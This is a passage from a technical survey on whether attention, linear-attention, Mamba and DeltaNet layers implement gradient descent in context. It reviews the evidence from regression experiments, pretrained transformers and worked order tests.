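The match depended on the training data and the architecture. A layer trained on a fixed set of 128 problems did not match gradient descent, but one trained on more than 2,048 matched it almost perfectly. Softmax attention with one head also fell short of gradient descent. For small z, e^z is roughly 1 + z, and the 1 contributes an average of the values that does not depend on the query. Two heads can cancel this average by subtracting one head's output from the other's. Trained two-head layers did roughly this and came much closer to gradient descent, though not as close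 as linear attention.

### Why training arrives at a preconditioned step

Several theoretical papers explain why training finds this solution. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear attention cannot do better than one gradient step on such a task. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

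The simplest case has d input dimensions, each with variance 1, and a single output. One step of size η from zero leaves, on average, the following share of the squared error that a prediction of zero would make:

1 − 2η + η² (1 + (d + 1)/n)

This is smallest at η = n/(n + d + 1), which agrees with the optimum of Ahn and colleagues. The remaining share of the error is then (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). With ten dimensions and ten examples, the best step size is 0.48 and 52% of the error remains, which is poor given that least squares could solve the problem exactly.

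Training produces a method as weak as a gradient step because the layer cannot represent a better one. A linear-attention layer only adds up products of a key, a value and a query, so training can change little besides the matrices that produce them. This makes it less surprising to find a gradient step in the trained weights. The result shows that training finds the best use of a very restricted layer, not that it is biased toward gradient descent over other algorithms.

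If the inputs have variance λ_i in direction i, the best layer computes

(1/n) Σ_j y_j x_jᵀ A x

where the matrix A has the following step size in direction i:

1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λ_i + (1/n) Σ_k λ_k )

A is a preconditioner, like the matrix P in recursive least squares. For two directions with variances 4 and 1, the step sizes approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances, as the number of examples grows. With only two examples, the step sizes are 0.12 and 0.25, which are smaller and closer together.

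Unlike P, which depends on the keys in the current sequence, A is part of the slow weights. It reflects the average problem seen in training and cannot adapt to a sequence with unusual inputs.

According to Ahn and colleagues, another group independently proved that training the slow weights by gradient descent reaches this optimum. The theory for one linear-attention layer therefore covers every step from the architecture to the trained result.

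### What several layers learn

Deeper models learned something better than repeated gradient descent. With two and with five linear-attention layers, von Oswald and colleagues obtained lower losses than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they named GD++ described the trained models well. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer changes the inputs:

x_j ← (I − γ X Xᵀ) x_j

The columns of X are the example inputs, and γ is a small number. Each eigenvalue λ of X Xᵀ measures how strongly the inputs extend in one direction, and the change turns it into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, eigenvalues of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5, so one step size now suits both directions, and the next gradient step removes more of the error. Unlike the matrix A above, this correction uses the inputs of the current sequence.

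The evidence from the weights is weaker for deeper models. In a two-layer model whose layers shared weights, averaging the trained and constructed weights again did not raise the loss. In a five-layer model without shared weights, GD++ matched the model's predictions once each layer had its own values of η and γ, but averaging the weights made the model worse.

The proofs also weaken as layers are added. Ahn and colleagues showed that stacked layers can perform several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and for two layers they identified the best solution within a restricted family of weights. For deeper models they proved only that algorithms of this kind, including GD++, are critical points of the outer loss, where the gradient is zero but a better solution may exist elsewhere. In their experiments, three-layer models did end up with the predicted structure and a loss close to zero.

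Real transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that transform each token separately. An MLP placed before linear attention can turn x into features in which the problem is linear, and attention can then fit a linear model to them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a model on sine waves, and it closely matched an MLP whose last layer they had adjusted with one gradient step.

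### Joining tokens into pairs

All of these constructions need x_i and y_i in the same token, but ordinary sequences do not pair them this way. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer model on inputs and outputs in alternating tokens. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, and it took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. The first layer probably copied each pair into one token, and the second layer then took the gradient step. This worked only with softmax attention in the first layer, because copying requires the layer to select a single token.

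A follow-up study asked whether the same thing happens when a model only learns to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, describe the result as mesa-optimization, meaning here that the optimizer arises from training and not from the model's design. Their sequences came from simulated systems. In the simplest case, each sequence has its own hidden matrix that determines how one vector s_i leads to the next. A model can infer this matrix by reducing

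½ Σ_i ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖²

Here s_i is the key, s_{i+1} is the value and the latest vector is the query. An attention layer can take a gradient step on this loss only if each token contains both its own vector and the previous one.

To test whether training produces such tokens, von Oswald and colleagues fitted linear probes to decode earlier vectors from the first layer's output in a standard seven-layer transformer. The probes recovered the previous vector almost perfectly and older ones much less accurately. The first layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous tokens, regardless of their content. When each vector revealed only part of the system's state, the probes could recover about four earlier vectors. This also fits the explanation, since a model then needs several partial observations to work out the full state.

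### What the later layers do

A single linear-attention layer given ready-made pairs again learned one gradient step almost exactly. Six such layers learned weights so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no change in the loss. The resulting formula was hard to interpret, so the researchers relied on two kinds of probe.

The first tried to read the next vector s_{t+1} from each layer. If the layers improve a linear model step by step, this should become easier with depth. The second looked for

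(Σ_{i<t} s_i s_iᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s_t

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This is the corrected query that MesaNet computes explicitly to obtain the least-squares prediction. Several linear-attention layers can approximate the correction, after which one gradient step is enough. This detour is useful because a token in a next-token predictor sees only the tokens before it. If such layers simply repeated the plain gradient step, every example would compute its residual from a different subset of the data, and the result would be biased.

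Both probes became more accurate with depth and sequence length in both linear-attention models and standard transformers. The errors of three- and seven-layer transformers also fell with sequence length almost exactly as the errors of this theoretical algorithm did after three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for low error, not for similarity to the transformers.

These results are less conclusive than a match between weights. Any method that refines its prediction from layer to layer would make the next vector easier to read. The corrected query is better evidence, because few other methods would need it. Two different methods could also have similar error curves if both are close to optimal.

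One experiment is evidence against an important alternative, that transformers predict by finding the most similar earlier vector and copying what followed it. That method depends on the softmax to pick out one match. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced individual softmax layers with linear-attention layers fitted to produce the same outputs. When the vectors had many dimensions, this barely raised the loss except in the first layer, which joins the tokens and needed the softmax.

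A mistake the trained models made also supports the researchers' account. The researchers gave the models regression problems as alternating inputs and outputs, without further training. A mechanism that joins every two neighbouring tokens correctly pairs x_i with y_i, but also pairs y_i with the unrelated x_{i+1}. The models' error rose briefly before it fell, and so did the error of ordinary least squares on the same overlapping pairs.

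### Gated layers: a weighted batch step

Since 2025, researchers have extended the analysis to recurrent layers with gates. In *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2025), the starting point is linear attention with a gate g_i that shrinks the state before each write. With x_i as the key and y_i as the value, the state that the test input reads is

Σ_i ω_i y_i x_iᵀ, with ω_i = g_{i+1} g_{i+2} ⋯ g_{n+1}

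This is one step of batch gradient descent from zero on a squared error that weights example i by ω_i. If a sequence switches from one function to another, a gate close to zero at the switch removes the outdated examples. But if no gate exceeds 1, a later example always has at least as much weight as an earlier one, so the layer cannot favour the first half of a sequence over the second, even if the first half is more relevant to the test input.

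Li and colleagues also studied sequences whose examples come from several related functions. They proved that, under mild conditions, the best combination of example weights and preconditioner is unique up to scaling, and they derived when gates improve on plain linear attention. These theorems describe what a gated layer can represent and which solution is best, but they do not by themselves show that training reaches that solution.

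The gates also do not turn the layer into DeltaNet, because it still never subtracts its prediction from a new value.

### Mamba and the word "online"

A proof about training exists for a simplified form of Mamba, the recurrent layer with diagonal transition matrices. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, showed that gradient-descent training from random weights leads to the update

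h_t = α h_{t−1} + (1 − α) c y_t x_t

Here h is the part of the state that matters for the prediction hᵀx, and c is a constant that depends on α, the number of dimensions and the number of examples. The result holds when the hidden state is large enough and the learning rate small enough. Experimental results were consistent with it.

Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent because it moves h towards c y_t x_t one example at a time. The delta rule for the same problem is

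h_t = h_{t−1} + β (y_t − h_{t−1}ᵀx_t) x_t

The delta rule subtracts the prediction for the current input, whereas Mamba's update subtracts a fixed share of the whole state. If c = 1 and β = 1 − α, the two agree on average, because the mean of (hᵀx)x over random inputs with variance 1 in every direction is h, but they differ on individual examples. Suppose h = (4, 3.25), which is correct for both examples above, and the pair with y = 5 at b appears again. The delta rule leaves h unchanged, but Mamba's update with α = 0.9 and c = 1 moves it to (3.9, 3.325), so the prediction at a falls from 4 to 3.9.

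Trained Mamba therefore makes an additive write with a decay gate. Its final prediction is a weighted batch gradient step from zero, the same kind that Li and colleagues describe. It is online only in that it reads one example at a time. Unlike DeltaNet, it does not evaluate each gradient at the model that the previous examples produced.

Jiang and colleagues also did not train the decay. They fixed α so that the first of N examples ends up with about half the weight of the last, and trained only the matrices that write to and read from the state. All examples in their task come from the same function, so there is no reason to favour recent ones. However, by the usual formula, the unequal weights reduce the effective sample size of a long sequence by only about 4%.

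### A recurrent layer designed for the batch step

Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, designed GRIL, a recurrent layer that can take the same batch step when inputs and outputs arrive as alternating tokens. GRIL processes three tokens at a time: x_t, y_t and the next input x_{t+1}. It adds y_t x_tᵀ to the state, reads the state with x_{t+1}, and then moves two tokens ahead, so each write covers exactly one example.

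The layer can combine its three tokens in many ways, but training from random weights produced the intended one. The loss was 0.206, versus 0.207 for an exact gradient step, and the weights matched the construction. Models with other window sizes did not reach the gradient-descent solution, even when a wider window contained the same three tokens. GRIL lies between a built-in and a learned optimizer, because its architecture was designed to make the gradient step easy to represent, but its weights were learned.

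### What DeltaNet's keys and values would have to encode

DeltaNet's built-in gradient step is a step on the regression problem only if the key contains x_i, the value contains y_i, and the query contains the test input. With joint tokens, which hold x_i and y_i together, the matrices W_K, W_V and W_Q can select these parts directly.

When inputs and targets alternate as tokens, the layer has to combine neighbouring tokens before it writes to memory, which DeltaNet's short convolution can do. When y_i arrives, the key should come from the previous token and the value from the current one. When the test input arrives, the query should come from the current token, so the same input serves first as a query and one token later as a key.

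Because the convolution works the same way at every position, it also produces a pair when x_{i+1} arrives, with y_i as the key and x_{i+1} as the value. This is the same meaningless pair that caused errors in the transformers. A write strength near zero would suppress this write, but only if the layer can distinguish inputs from outputs.

Song and Chen provide limited evidence of what trained language models do at this stage. They replaced the convolutions in Kimi Delta Attention with a small attention window over four tokens. The window gave the most weight to the current token in 94% of cases for queries, but to the previous token in about a third of cases for keys and values. Writes therefore often carry information from the previous token. But this happened about equally often for keys and values, so these averages do not show that keys come from one token and values from the next.

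### DeltaNet trained on regression

In the 2026 version of their paper, Tian and colleagues also trained DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet on their regression task, with ten dimensions and ten examples. The table shows these results alongside the errors of standard algorithms.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.411 |
| One batch step | 0.207 |
| GRIL, one layer | 0.206 |
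| Online steps, one pass over the examples | 0.160 |
| DeltaNet, one layer | 0.154 to 0.158 |
| Gated DeltaNet, one layer | 0.152 to 0.155 |
| Ten batch steps | 0.105 |
| Gated DeltaNet, four layers | 0.040 |
| DeltaNet, four layers | 0.030 to 0.031 |
| Least squares | 0.000 |

A single DeltaNet layer clearly does better than one step of batch gradient descent. Tian and colleagues conclude that the layer implements a different and more aggressive update. Its error is close to that of one pass of online gradient descent, as expected if its keys and values encode the examples.

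If each write in the online pass removes the full error on one example, and the inputs point in random directions in d dimensions, each write removes on average 1/d of the squared distance between the current model and the correct one. After n examples, the average share remaining is (1 − 1/d)ⁿ. With ten dimensions and ten examples, this is 35%, compared with 52% for the best single batch step. With 100 examples, it is 0.003%, compared with 10%. An additive layer therefore cannot match repeated corrections on noise-free problems at any step size. The advantage shrinks when the outputs are noisy, because full-strength writes also fit the noise.

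Similar errors do not prove that DeltaNet runs this algorithm. Tian and colleagues compared GRIL's weights with a construction but did not do the same for DeltaNet, and different write strengths or a mixture of correct and meaningless pairs might give similar errors. It is even less clear what the four-layer models do, since their errors are well below those of ten batch steps. Their solution improves from layer to layer, but it is unknown whether the mechanism resembles GD++.

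### From linear functions to tables

A larger experiment used a more practical form of the same task. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, trained models to read a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row. The models had 12.5 million parameters and trained on synthetic tables with at most 1,000 rows. On 30 real datasets of similar size, DeltaNet reached an average score of 0.8860, compared with 0.8817 for causal linear attention and 0.8900 for softmax attention. (The score, ROC-AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.)

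DeltaNet also did better than a linear-attention model that processed all rows at once (0.8833), even though DeltaNet's state depends on the order of the rows, which has no meaning in a table. On this task, correcting errors helped more than favouring recent rows hurt.

The benefit did not carry over to much longer tables, and DeltaNet's predictions deteriorated beyond about two to four times the number of rows used in training. Schnurr and colleagues found that the state was large enough to hold a good solution, but it drifted in the deeper layers, and the learned write strengths (β) suited only the training length. Making β smaller as the table grew stabilized the model.

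This remedy is familiar from online gradient descent. When data are noisy, steps of constant size keep pulling the model toward the latest examples, and shrinking the steps lets it settle on an average. Ordinary training on short tables does not train DeltaNet's slow weights to keep reducing β on long ones. The gradient-descent view therefore correctly suggests how to repair the layer. It is less certain that the trained model fits the table's labels by gradient descent, because Schnurr and colleagues compared scores and states but did not test whether the model's keys and values contain the rows' features and labels.

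## Pretrained transformers: the dispute over implicit gradient descent

Large language models also learn from examples in their input, although they train on ordinary text rather than regression problems. A prompt can list several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with a new review for the model to label. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) explained this ability as an implicit form of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. They argued that the attention layers turn the examples into a weight update, so a prompted model behaves like one that has taken gradient steps on those examples.

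This claim is bolder than the one about regression. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that von Oswald and colleagues used "gradient descent" to mean steps on a small linear model that the network represents internally, whereas Dai and colleagues meant steps on the language model itself. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, Johannes von Oswald limited his own claim to attention-only transformers and the simple problems studied.

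### Attention over examples as a weight update

Dai and colleagues drop the softmax and split the remaining sum over past tokens into the tokens of the question and the tokens of the examples:

o = (Σ_{question} v_i k_iᵀ) q + (Σ_{examples} v_j k_jᵀ) q = (W_0 + ΔW) q

Without examples, the layer would compute W_0 q. Adding examples to the prompt therefore has the same effect as adding ΔW to a weight matrix.

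As in the test-time training layers, a gradient step on a linear layer adds an outer product e_j x_jᵀ to the weights, where x_j is the layer's input and e_j comes from the gradient of the loss. This has the same form as v_j k_jᵀ, so Dai and colleagues call the attention values "meta-gradients".

The two expressions match in form, but e_j comes from comparing an output with a target, while v_j = W_V x_j involves no such comparison. ΔW is the additive write of linear attention, which in general is a gradient step only on the inner-product loss. A trained network could put residuals into its values, as the deeper regression models do, but the algebra is no reason to expect this. GPT models also use softmax attention, in which extra examples reduce the attention on the question's own tokens, so W_0 does not stay fixed.

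### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues therefore also compared the two procedures in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using up to 32 examples on six text classification datasets. They fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, taking one step per example, in the order the examples appeared in the prompt.

| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
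|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrects | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of the attention weights on the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of the attention to example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

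The high overlap in corrected errors is largely a result of prompting's high accuracy. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with a prompt. Prompting therefore cut the error rate from 29.5% to 7.3%. Even if none of the remaining errors were new, prompting must have corrected at least three quarters of the original ones, whether or not it works like fine-tuning. The 19-point gap in accuracy between prompting and fine-tuning also suggests that the two methods differ.

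The similarities in attention output are well above chance but small. If two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the part of each that lies along the other accounts for only 4% of its squared length.

Dai and colleagues also argued that because momentum often improves gradient descent, it should improve attention. They added a running average of past values to the attention output, and perplexity fell from 15.14 to 15.02. However, momentum on the update ΔW would average outer products, so its contribution to the output would depend on the query, whereas their extra term is the same for every query. They note that this term strengthens the preference for recent tokens, which already helps language models, so the gain can be explained without gradient descent.

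### What untrained models score

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the similarity measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output to length 1 before computing the changes. Suppose that the output without examples is a vector z of length 1, and that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated vectors r and r′ of length √3, orthogonal to z and to each other. Both new outputs have length 2, so the changes after rescaling are

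(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2

Both contain −z, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without rescaling, the similarity is zero. In the real model, leaving out the rescaling lowered the average from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues also applied the measures to networks with random weights. In-context learning appears only through training, so a similarity in an untrained network cannot come from a learned optimizer. They compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention weights, rather than comparing the weights themselves. The table gives averages over the five datasets for which they report this test.

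| Network | Attention output | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The similarity of attention outputs is therefore not evidence for a learned optimizer. The results for attention weights are more mixed. The trained model scored highest on average, but mostly because of one dataset, where it scored 0.31 and the untrained network scored 0.05.

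Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that each layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas the gradient that fine-tunes a layer also depends on all later layers. They designed a version of gradient descent without this dependence, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from that. Similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. A weaker version of the hypothesis could therefore still hold, but the scores are still low, and they caution that the larger gradients of their method may explain part of the increase.

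### Hand-set weights, order and output distributions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to inferring that language models perform gradient descent because suitable weights could implement it. The regression models were trained on sequences of the same kind as the test problems, which are rare in ordinary text. Shen and colleagues also note that the von Oswald construction sets almost all entries of the key and query matrices to zero. At the size of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries would have to be zero, but the real matrices are far denser.

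The argument about training data is good, but the count of zeros is weak evidence. Rotating the coordinates of the token representations and the weights together would fill in the zeros without changing what a linear-attention layer computes. Training a single such layer on regression does produce weights equivalent to the construction.

They next argue that if in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. A batch gradient step doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but the output of a prompted language model does. Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on one example at a time, which makes order matter. Shen and colleagues had tested this possibility too. They gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied more with prompting than with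 fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common optimizer.

This rules out an exact match with those fine-tuning procedures, but not every form of internal gradient descent. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the representation of an example depends on its place in the prompt. Even a layer that took an exact batch gradient step on these representations would give different results if the examples were reordered.

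Shen and colleagues then compared the whole output distributions of prompting and fine-tuning on four datasets. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, for 200 passes over the examples. The ten most probable tokens under prompting overlapped more with those from a prompt with the same examples in another order than with those from any fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed more examples than prompting. On news articles, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, while prompting reached a comparable level with far fewer.

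However, models fine-tuned with different step sizes and training lengths also mostly had little overlap with one another. Low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning therefore cannot rule out that prompting is gradient descent, since two runs of gradient descent would fail the same test. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all the internal models a transformer might be updating, and conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

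### Newton's method on the regression task

Even for regression, transformers may not implement gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on problems with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 examples. They fitted a separate readout to each layer and found the number of steps of a known algorithm that best matched that layer's predictions.

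One candidate was an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of H = Σ x_i x_iᵀ:

M ← 2M − MHM

In one dimension, the share of the error that remains is 1 − MH. Each Newton iteration squares this share, whereas plain gradient descent multiplies it by a constant. If the share starts at 0.9, six Newton iterations reduce it to 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. Gradient descent that removes a tenth of the error per step needs 63 steps to reach the same point.

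Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced the transformer by the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. The equivalent number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers matched hundreds of steps. When half of the input directions had 100 times the variance of the others, the transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the transformer uses Newton's method specifically, because BFGS, another method that uses curvature, fits about as well. They also proved that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, but this construction does not explain how each trained layer could match about three iterations.

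Fu and colleagues mention a reply by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can implicitly approximate the inverse used in Newton's method and converge as fast. GD++, which described von Oswald's deeper models, also goes beyond plain gradient descent because it transforms the inputs at every layer. The dispute here is partly about what counts as gradient descent. Newton's method minimizes the same squared error, so these results are evidence against plain gradient descent but support the broader idea that the network runs an optimization algorithm. The models were trained on regression, so the results are not direct evidence about language models either way.

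The same study included an LSTM, an older recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. The LSTM had larger errors than the transformer and fitted recent examples better than early ones, as online gradient descent does. Fu and colleagues suggest that limited memory forces a network to learn roughly online.

### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

A transformer block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, moved the implicit weight update from the attention layer to the MLP, which makes it exact even with the softmax. Let z be the attention output for a token without the context, z_C the output with it, and W the first matrix of the MLP. The context changes the MLP's input from z to z_C. Changing W instead has the same effect:

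W z_C = (W + ΔW) z, with ΔW = W(z_C − z) zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Because ΔW z = W(z_C − z), adding ΔW to W gives (W + ΔW)z = Wz_C. ΔW is a single outer product, and it has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that satisfies this equation. Blocks that add their input back to their output also need a change in a bias vector.

For example, let W be the row (1, 3), z = (1, 0) and z_C = (0.6, 0.8). The context raises W's output from 1 to 3. The update is ΔW = (2, 0), and the updated weights (3, 3) applied to z also give 3. But for a token whose attention output without context is (0, 1), this update leaves W's output unchanged, even if the context would have changed it. The update therefore has to change with every token, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which produces one set of weights for all inputs.

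*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result to any token position and any block. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, tested it on Google's Gemma 3 models and on Falcon 7B. For each new token, they ran the model with its prompt, recorded the activations, and computed layer by layer weight changes that reproduced those activations without the prompt. In 32-bit arithmetic, the altered Gemma model produced the same tokens as the original. In a 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5%, but a numerically more stable formula restored it to 100%.

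These experiments verify the algebra on released models, but they do not test whether the models learn by gradient descent. The weight changes are computed from the same activations they have to reproduce, so only numerical problems could prevent a match. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot, which gives the model no labelled examples to learn from. Goldwaser and colleagues write that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer executes this learning algorithm.

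### Why a weight update is not yet optimization

The update of Dherin and colleagues is in fact a full-strength delta-rule write. With the key z, the value v = W z_C and the write strength 1/‖z‖², the delta rule gives

W + (v − Wz) zᵀ / ‖z‖²

This is exactly W + ΔW, so the update is a gradient step on ½‖Wz − v‖² that reduces the loss to zero. But v is whatever the model computed with the context. If misleading examples made the model's answer worse, the same formula would produce an update towards the worse answer, and the loss would still fall to zero. The fall in loss is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything.

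The same freedom exists for almost any change in output, because matching one output for one nonzero input constrains only a few combinations of a matrix's many entries. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates reproduce the effect of a prompt. Dherin and colleagues' theorem also holds for untrained networks and for networks with recurrent layers in place of attention.

Dherin and colleagues describe the updates for a growing context as online gradient descent, with a different linear loss for each token. They concede that any sequence of additive updates can be described this way, but argue that their result is informative because of the particular gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output. They also support the link to learning with an experiment on transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples. The implicit updates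 reduced the test error much as fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples did, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. This is better evidence than the algebra, because the regression error does not depend on how the computation is written. But the models were trained specifically for regression, so the experiment does not settle the question for language models.

In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) show that when a prompt contains a model's earlier answers and their scores, attention with suitable weights can combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much as a reinforcement learning algorithm does. This newer proposal has similar limits, since the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

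### Evidence that could settle the question

To show that a language model reduces a loss, researchers have to choose the loss before they look at the model's output. The error on the labels in the prompt is a natural choice. If the model reduces this error, the labels should affect its predictions. Dherin and colleagues cite mixed findings on whether they do. Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels often do little harm, which suggests that the examples mainly help a model recognize a task it already knows. Wei and colleagues found that larger models do learn from switched labels.

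The size of the update should also depend on the error, as it does under the delta rule but not with an additive write. Structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recently encountered sentence structure, offers a test. For example, after "she gave the dog a bone", people become more likely to use that structure instead of the one in "she gave a bone to the dog". *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that error-driven learning predicts a stronger effect when the first structure is unusual for its verb, while simple lingering activation does not. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found this pattern in language models. This result is evidence against purely additive accounts, but it does not distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian updating, which would also change a model's expectations more after a surprise.

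A more specific test would vary the label of one example in a prompt with numerical labels, to find the label for which adding the example doesn't change the model's other predictions. If the model corrects a squared error one example at a time, this label should equal the model's earlier prediction for that example, and should move when other examples change that prediction. If the write is purely additive, the label should stay the same. Only a label that moves would be informative, because a single batch gradient step from zero also reduces the squared error but would look additive.

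Researchers would also need to find the prediction error inside the network, alter it, and check that later predictions change by the amount the proposed algorithm implies. Untrained networks should fail this test, and so should models that merely copy the label of the most similar example.

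## Built-in and learned gradient descent compared

DeltaNet's update equation is a gradient descent step by design, whereas gradient descent in trained attention is a hypothesis about what the slow weights have learned to compute. The table compares DeltaNet with linear attention trained on regression problems, the learned case with the strongest evidence.

| | DeltaNet | Linear attention trained on regression |
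|---|---|---|
| Who chose the loss | The designers chose the recall error | Nobody built one in; researchers infer it from the trained network |
| Targets | Value vectors that the layer computes itself | The labels in the input |
| What changes | A stored matrix, the state | Residuals in the tokens' activations |
| Online or batch | One online step per token | One batch step per layer, if all examples can attend to one another |
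| One layer | A full pass over the sequence, with correction | A single step from zero, without correction |
| A stack of layers | Each layer has its own pairs and its own problem | Each layer continues the same problem |
| Step size | β, computed afresh for each token | Fixed in the slow weights by training |
| Evidence | The update equation | Measurements of weights, activations and predictions |
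| What would refute it | Only a different equation; experiments can show at most that the step is unimportant | Weights or activations that do not match the proposed step |

The delta rule's update is a gradient step on the recall error for any keys, values and write strengths, so no experiment on a trained DeltaNet could show otherwise. A model retrained without the correction might do equally well, but that would only show that the step is unnecessary. For attention, experiments can test whether a trained layer performs gradient descent, and sometimes they show that it doesn't. For example, when von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer on a fixed set of 128 problems, it did not match gradient descent.

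Stacked layers also relate to each other differently. A second DeltaNet layer computes new keys and values from the first layer's outputs, and nothing in the design makes it continue the first layer's optimization. In the regression construction, each layer continues from the residuals that the previous layer left in the tokens, so those residuals show how far the optimization has progressed.

### The order test

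Some of these differences show up in the outputs. In the three-write example, the layer stores 4 at a = (1, 0), then 5 at b = (0.6, 0.8), then 1 at a. In regression terms, the keys are the inputs and the values are the labels. The table shows the final linear model for this order and for the order with a's two values swapped.

| Method | Values 4, 5, 1 | Values 1, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One batch step from zero, step size 1 | (8, 4) | (8, 4) |
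| Least squares | (2.5, 4.375) | (2.5, 4.375) |
| Additive write with decay, α = 0.5 | (3.5, 2) | (5.75, 2) |
| DeltaNet, β = 1 | (1, 2.08) | (4, 3.52) |

The batch step sums the same three products in either order. DeltaNet starts each step from the previous state, so it returns the last value written at a. If a layer gives different results for the two orders, it is not taking a single batch step with equal weights.

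Decay and error correction both make a layer sensitive to the order of its examples, so order sensitivity alone does not establish error correction. The Mamba layer that Jiang and colleagues trained gives recent examples more weight but never subtracts a prediction. Changing an early value, such as raising the first value from 4 to 5, distinguishes the two. With the decaying additive write, the final readings rise by 0.25 at a and 0.15 at b. In DeltaNet, the reading at a stays at 1 and the reading at b falls from 2.264 to 1.88. The larger first value leaves less for the write at b to add, and the last write then removes the surplus at a, which lowers the reading at b further. Raising the first value cannot lower the reading at b under an additive write with a positive gate, because the two keys have a positive dot product.

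Neither test separates a built-in optimizer from a learned one. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which changes what a stack of attention layers computes. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, proved that, as layers are added, such a causal stack converges to one pass of the delta rule with step size 1/‖x‖², and not to least squares. With a step size of 1, three layers are enough to get there in the example:

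(8, 4) → (−0.44, 2.08) → (1, 2.08)

The first layer takes the batch step. Each example's residual is then computed from the examples up to its own position, which gives 0, −2.4 and −7. The second layer adds the product of each residual and its key. This leaves a residual of 1.44 on the last example, which the third layer removes. In the other order, the same three layers end at (4, 3.52).

The stack's final coefficients, 4, 2.6 and −4.56, solve the same triangular system as DeltaNet's parallel method. In general, if keys have unit length, n causal layers of this kind reproduce n full-strength delta-rule writes, because each layer permanently reduces at least one more residual to zero.

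The stack stops improving at this point because no example has any residual left at its own position, even though the final model returns 2.264 for b instead of 5. This stack and a single DeltaNet layer are indistinguishable by their inputs and outputs alone, but they are easy to tell apart internally because the stack's residuals shrink from layer to layer, while DeltaNet's state changes from token to token.

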